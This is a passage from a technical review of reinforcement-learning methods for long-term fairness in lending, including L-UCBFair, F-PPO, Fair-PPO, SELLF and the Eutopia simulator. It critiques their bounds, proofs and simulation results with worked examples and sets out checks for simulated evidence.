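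$$H^2\sqrt{d^3K}.$$

The average per episode therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt K$. Ignoring constants, with 150 rounds per episode and ten features, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss, and so is uninformative, for about the first 22 million episodes. Distortion is also summed over episodes before it is compared with the limit, so a very fair episode can offset an unfair one. In the experiments, a neural network first had to estimate the features offline, which requires some data on how populations respond.

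Yin and colleagues also tried R-TD3, a deep reinforcement learning method without any guarantee. In round $t$ it minimises

$$\left(1-\frac tH\right)\times\text{loss}+\frac tH\times\text{disparity}.$$

Disparity has a weight of 0.1 in round 15 of 150 and 0.9 in round 135. A discount factor would instead give later rounds less weight. The growing weight leaves the lender free to be unfair at first if that leads to a better population later, which is hard on the people who apply first.

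In the simulations, behaviour with higher payoffs spreads through each group, a rule taken from evolutionary game theory. One set of simulations used the Adult dataset of American incomes, with 16 starting states and 150 rounds. Both learning methods, L-UCBFair and R-TD3, led both groups to high qualification rates. Lenders that looked only one round ahead left the groups with unequal rates and earned less in the long run. One of these lenders, which was penalised for unequal approval rates, violated parity increasingly over time. In a synthetic setting where higher acceptance rates lowered qualification rates, L-UCBFair accepted lower rewards early on but earned more overall. Both methods also equalised qualification rates when that was the constraint, R-TD3 with a lower loss than L-UCBFair.

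The short-sighted lenders were a weak baseline, though, because the reward in these runs counted qualified people accepted and did not penalise accepting unqualified ones. In any single round, a lender would therefore do best by accepting everybody, which also satisfies demographic parity perfectly. Since reward and parity didn't conflict within a round, the growing violation may come from the approximate method that trained the short-sighted lender. A lender that loses money on defaults would have been a more informative comparison.

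### Fairness penalties in policy-gradient training

Later work often builds on *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which adjusts a neural network's action probabilities in small steps. PPO makes an action more likely if it has a positive *advantage*, meaning it leads to more reward than the policy's average in that state. A fairness penalty can change the advantage or the overall training objective.

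Hu, Lear and Zhang (2024), in *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning*, change the advantage. They measure long-term unfairness by the *Wasserstein distance* $W_t$, the average distance by which one would have to move one group's scores to match the other's. If everyone in group A has a score of 500 and everyone in group B has 600, the distance is 100. Their method, F-PPO, adds a multiple of this term to the advantage:

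$$\begin{cases}\min(0,\;W_t-W_{t+1}) & \text{if the gap in recent decisions exceeds a limit,}\\ \max(0,\;W_t-W_{t+1}) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An action loses credit if recent decisions are unfair and the score distance grows, and gains credit if recent decisions are fair and the distance shrinks. In the mixed cases, its credit stays the same.

F-PPO also overrides some decisions directly, a step called *action massaging*. It reverses a decision if doing so would reduce the recent gap and the policy gave the two options similar probabilities. In the lending experiment, the second condition loosens so much during training that, by the last of 350 rounds, the published settings allow F-PPO to reverse a decision that the policy would make 99% of the time.

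In that experiment, all the lenders earned similar rewards. F-PPO and POCAR, an earlier method that adds a penalty for static unfairness to the advantage, both kept the gap in true positive rates below 0.1. F-PPO's score distance was the smallest and kept falling, while POCAR's grew.

Hu and colleagues justify their distance by proving that when it is small, any decision rule whose approval probability changes gradually with the score has a small demographic parity gap. This result doesn't cover a cutoff, where the approval probability jumps from 0 to 1. If everyone in A scores 649, everyone in B scores 650 and the cutoff is 650, the distance is one point, yet the bank approves all of B and none of A.

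La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, subtract a penalty from the training objective instead. Their Fair-PPO penalises

$$\alpha\times\text{gap in past returns}+\beta\times\text{gap in predicted returns}.$$

The second term lets the method respond before a gap has built up. Fair-PPO was fairer but less efficient than ordinary PPO in two test settings, a berry-collecting game where some players move at half speed and a simulated hospital where some patients need help moving around. Neither closely resembles lending. With a penalty on predictions, training can also shrink the predicted gap by making the predictions worse. A separate term in the objective rewards accurate predictions, which should limit this but may not prevent it.

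### When the lender misjudges one group more than the other

Groups that would become equal under accurate lending can stay apart if the lender ranks one group's applicants less accurately. *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* adds a number $\alpha$ to the lending model described earlier, to represent how poorly the lender tells good borrowers from bad. The group's next mean repayment probability becomes

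$$\mu_{t+1}=\beta p_+\big[(1-\alpha)\mu_++\alpha\mu_t\big]+\nu(1-p_+).$$

With $\alpha=0$, the lender picks the best borrowers, whose average is $\mu_+$. With $\alpha=1$, its choice is no better than random, so the borrowers it picks have the group's average, $\mu_t$.

Take the earlier values, $\beta=0.8$, $\nu=0.4$, $c=2$ and a threshold of 0.5, under which an accurately judged group settles at 0.5. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 for group A. If A starts at 0.5, its next mean is

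$$0.8\times0.5\times(0.5\times0.75+0.5\times0.5)+0.4\times0.5=0.45,$$

and it eventually settles at about 0.42. Both groups face the same threshold and would respond in the same way to the same loans. A ends up behind only because more of its loans go to people who can't repay.

Williams and Kolter state that two groups with equal $\alpha$ still reach parity under a fairness constraint, while groups with different $\alpha$ never do, except in trivial cases. These cases include separate thresholds chosen to make the groups meet. In the example, the bank could bring B down to 0.42 with a threshold well above 0.8, which would again achieve equality by holding one group back.

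Their proof for equal $\alpha$ is incomplete when the groups have separate thresholds, because it uses the wrong sign in the formula for the best threshold. The correct formula is

$$\frac{\nu-\alpha\beta\mu}{\beta(1-\alpha)}.$$

For $\alpha=0.5$ and a mean of 0.4, this gives 0.6, which is higher than the 0.5 that was best with accurate ranking. A lender with a threshold of 0.55 would then be more lenient than is best for borrowers, so lowering the threshold for the group that is behind could hurt it, which the proof assumes can't happen.

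Extreme misjudgement can make the groups equal. Suppose the lender knows only each applicant's group and treats everyone as having the group's average repayment probability. Let this average be 0.41 for A and 0.6 for B, with an approval threshold of 0.5. The lender refuses all of A, and A's average moves to 0.4. It approves all of B, and B's average drops to 0.48. This is below the threshold, so the lender then refuses all of B, and B's average also moves to 0.4. Mouzannar and colleagues also found that biased estimates need not prevent equality in their model, and Williams and Kolter conclude that the effect of stereotypes depends on the model.

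### Separating unfair dynamics from unfair decisions

One group may fall behind because of the lender's decisions or because of what happens to people afterwards. Deng, Jiang and colleagues, in *What Hides behind Unfairness?* (2024), separate these causes by asking how group A's outcomes would change if it kept its own states and decisions but otherwise responded as group B does. They call this change the *direct effect* of group membership. The environment satisfies *dynamics fairness* if membership does not directly affect the reward or the next state.

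As an example, suppose everyone starts with the same credit score.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 40% | 70% |
| Average score change after approval | +10 | +20 |
| Average score change after refusal | −5 | −5 |
| Average change for the group | +1 | +12.5 |

B gains 11.5 points more than A. If A kept its 40% approval rate but gained 20 points from each approval, its average change would be $0.4\times20-0.6\times5=5$. This is 4 points more than A's actual change, so the direct effect is 4 points. The other 7.5 points come from the lender's lower approval rate for A. If the groups had started with different scores, some of those 7.5 points would reflect their history.

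The general formula for the next state is

$$\sum_{s,a}\Big(\mathbb E[S'\mid B,s,a]-\mathbb E[S'\mid A,s,a]\Big)P(s,a\mid A).$$

Every term can be estimated from observed data, without changing anyone's group. If the direct effect isn't zero, equal treatment may still leave the groups unequal. Deng and colleagues argue that the lender must then treat the disadvantaged group differently to equalise long-term well-being.

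A zero doesn't prove that the dynamics are fair. If B gains 10 points more than A from loans at low scores and 10 points less at high scores, the differences can cancel. The formula also puts no weight on decisions that A never receives. If the lender refuses everyone in A with a score below 600, the data don't show how those people would have responded to a loan.

The division of blame also depends on what the state records. Suppose the lender's score ranks A's applicants inaccurately, as in Williams and Kolter's model. Members of A and B with the same recorded score then differ in true ability to repay, and their later scores differ too. The calculation will show unfair dynamics, although the lender's own score is the cause.

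Deng and colleagues tested the formula in a simulator where an agent sends inspectors to two neighbourhoods with problems such as rat infestations. They ran 64 versions with different reward rules and 64 with different transitions. The estimates were close to zero when the rules were the same for both groups, and grew as the rules became more unequal. Their algorithm, InsightFair, checks for a direct effect before it plans, and allows unequal treatment if it finds one. It reduced the gap in well-being considerably, with a slightly lower return than a planner that ignored fairness.

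### Outcomes that the lender never sees

Lenders observe repayment only for the people they approve. Researchers call these outcomes *selective labels*. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, by Valdrighi and colleagues, shows that measuring fairness only among approved applicants can completely hide a gap between groups. Suppose each group has 100 qualified applicants, and the bank approves 30 in A and 90 in B. Among approved qualified people, the approval rate is 100% in both groups by definition, so the measured gap is zero even though the true gap is 60 percentage points.

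A better approach is to predict the missing outcomes. The bank uses the real outcome for everyone it approved and a predicted one for everyone it refused. For the gap in qualification rates, this gives

$$\text{observed gap}=\text{true gap}+(r_A\epsilon_A-r_B\epsilon_B),$$

where $r$ is the share of the group that the bank refused and $\epsilon$ is the average overestimate of qualification among those people. The next table shows a case where the bank overestimates both groups' refused applicants by the same amount.

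| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly qualified | 46% | 50% |
| Refused | 60% | 20% |
| Overestimate among refused applicants | 10 points | 10 points |
| Qualification rate the bank calculates | 52% | 52% |

The bank sees no gap, although group A is 4 points behind. A predictor that is equally wrong about both groups can still hide a gap, because the bank relies more on the predictor for the group that the bank refuses more often.

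To guarantee a true gap of at most 0.05, it is enough to keep both the observed gap and the prediction term within 0.025. For equality of opportunity, the predictor's errors distort each group's approval rate by a multiplier, and the limits are tighter. (Demographic parity needs no predictions, because the bank knows whom it approved.)

The bank can't directly measure its errors on refused applicants, so Valdrighi and colleagues estimate them from similar applicants it approved. If applicants with some profile had a 10% chance of approval, each one approved represents nine who were refused, while at 50% each represents one. This works only if everyone the bank might refuse had some chance of approval, which rules out a strict cutoff. The method combines all past policies, so a profile with a 10% chance of approval under one policy and 50% under another has a 55% chance of approval under at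 least one. This seems to assume that each policy faced the same mix of applicants, which is doubtful in a model where policies change that mix.

The SELLF algorithm adds three things to PPO. It penalises observed gaps above half the limit. It trains the predictor on approved applicants, reweighted to resemble the whole population. It also penalises policies that almost never approve some profiles, so that the bank keeps collecting evidence about them.

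In the lending simulation, each applicant has a score from 1 to 10, which rises by one after a repayment, falls by one after a default and doesn't change after a refusal. The lender starts with 1,000, earns 0.2 on each repaid loan and loses 0.8 on each default. The gaps below are differences in approval rates among qualified applicants, and the limit on these gaps is 0.05.

| Lender | Average gap | Gain on the starting 1,000 |
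|---|---|---|
| PPO, no fairness term | 0.38 | 625 |
| POCAR, fairness measured among approved applicants | 0.37 | 627 |
| ELBERT, fairness measured among approved applicants | 0.30 | 630 |
| POCAR with every outcome visible | 0.05 | 157 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 246 |
| SELLF, refusing outright below a 25% approval chance | 0.05 | 326 |

POCAR and ELBERT behaved much like PPO because the gap they observed was always zero. SELLF met the limit without observing the hidden outcomes, but its gain was only about 39% of PPO's. It even outperformed the lender that observed every outcome. More information can't make the best available policy worse, so that lender's result isn't an upper bound on what is possible. That lender learned by a different method and approved fewer people.

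Exploration can also harm borrowers. In this simulation, a loan raises a borrower's expected score if the chance of repayment is above 0.5, while the lender breaks even at 0.8. Exploratory loans to people between those levels help the borrowers on average but lose the lender money. Loans to people below 0.5 hurt both the borrower and the lender on average.

The results were weaker elsewhere. In a school simulation based on Brazilian exam data, SELLF and the agent that saw every outcome both had a gap of 0.12 in qualification rates, against 0.15 for PPO, and no agent met the limit. In a bail simulation, SELLF's gap was 0.05, against 0.08 for the agent that saw every outcome. The agent with the highest reward in that simulation finished with exactly the 1,000 it started with, evidently because it never released anyone.

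The penalty that encourages exploration also needs careful tuning. In one set of lending runs, a weight of 0.1 gave the smallest true gap, while 0.2 gave the largest because the lender approved too many people. Valdrighi and colleagues could see this because their simulator gave them the hidden outcomes, which a bank wouldn't have.

### Learners and objectives in Eutopia

People may also be missing from the data because they never apply. In Palit and colleagues' Eutopia simulator, past approvals and wealth affect who applies. Each approval briefly raises the application rate of the applicant's group, by the same amount for men and women. The standard learner uses an ordinary policy-gradient method, while the *performative* learner also accounts for how its policy changes who applies.

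They trained both learners on several objectives. The first three fairness objectives below use true positive rates (TPR), and the last three use average wealth.

| Objective, besides profit | Standard: profit (millions) | Standard: wealth gap | Performative: profit (millions) | Performative: wealth gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 3,138 | 7.5 | 1,181 |
| Small TPR gap | 1.1 | 3,155 | 7.4 | 1,087 |
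| High TPR for the worse-off group | 1.1 | 3,177 | 6.7 | 208 |
| High total TPR | 1.1 | 3,116 | 6.8 | 535 |
| Small wealth gap | 0.4 | 745 | 4.9 | 47 |
| High wealth for the worse-off group | 1.1 | 3,190 | 1.3 | 3,082 |
| High total wealth | 1.1 | 3,170 | 4.7 | 1,956 |

The performative learner did better on both measures in every row, but part of its large lead may reflect a failure to train the standard learner properly. The standard learner approved nearly everyone under all but one of the objectives, even when its only objective was profit. A lender can usually increase its profit by refusing likely defaulters, whether or not it understands who will apply next.

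The gap of 208 is also misleading because it is an average over ten runs with a standard deviation of 1,329. Ten non-negative gaps averaging 208 can't have a standard deviation above about 660, so some runs must have ended with women ahead and counted as negative. The typical gap was around 1,300 in one direction or the other. When the objective penalised the wealth gap itself, the mean was 47 and the standard deviation 82, so those runs did end close to equality.

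When the objective was to maximise the worse-off group's wealth, women's wealth grew about ten times as much as men's, which evidently left women far ahead. This objective should favour men once they fall behind, so the learner seems to have caused this result, not maximin welfare.

The objectives also affected who got loans at all. When the performative learner used TPR, between 15% and 26% of each group never received a loan. When it used wealth, almost everyone received one, apart from 6% of men under the total-wealth objective. Under the TPR objectives, women also gradually stopped applying. A penalty on the TPR gap didn't prevent this, because it only equalises treatment among people who apply. With the penalty, the share of women who got a loan in a given episode peaked at roughly 5% to 7% and then fell to 1.8%, while the men's share kept rising.

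Eutopia keeps each person's chance of default fixed, so a loan can make someone richer but no more likely to repay. Its results therefore cover access to credit and wealth growth, but not whether lending equalises qualification rates.

### Checks on simulated evidence

Most of these experiments take real data from one date, such as credit scores or incomes, and add assumed rules for what happens next. Yin and colleagues point out that truly validating such methods requires using them on real people, which may be impractical or unethical. Readers can still ask for several checks.

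One way to handle uncertain transitions is to vary them and find where the conclusion reverses. For a borrower who repays with probability 0.7 and loses 150 points after a default, a loan raises the score on average only if a repayment adds more than about 64 points. With this break-even figure, readers can judge whether the assumption is plausible much more easily than they could from a single simulation that sets the gain at 75 points.

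A model that predicts one round well can still be far off over many rounds. In the earlier example, where 95% of the gap carried over to the next round, a 40-point gap took 72 rounds to fall below one point. If 97% carried over, it would take 122 rounds. A study that fits its transitions to data should show how much its long-run results change when the fitted values vary within their margin of error.

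Experiments should also use several starting states, and preferably swap the groups' starting positions. If the swap reverses the gap, the groups are at different equilibria because of their history, and temporary help might be enough to close the gap. If the same group still falls behind, the cause is probably in the transitions or the policy.

Results should include each group's levels as well as the gaps between groups. A smaller Wasserstein distance, or a smaller wealth gap in Eutopia, can mean that the weaker group improved or that the stronger one declined. Each group's qualification rate, approval rate and average wealth would show which happened, especially alongside the levels under the old policy. Results should also include the spread across runs, and averages should use the absolute size of each gap so that opposite gaps don't cancel.

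Finally, the lender in the experiment should have only the information that a real lender would have, and researchers should choose its settings using only that information. They should also compare it with a well-trained lender that plans ahead for profit alone. Otherwise, they may attribute gains from planning to the fairness constraint.
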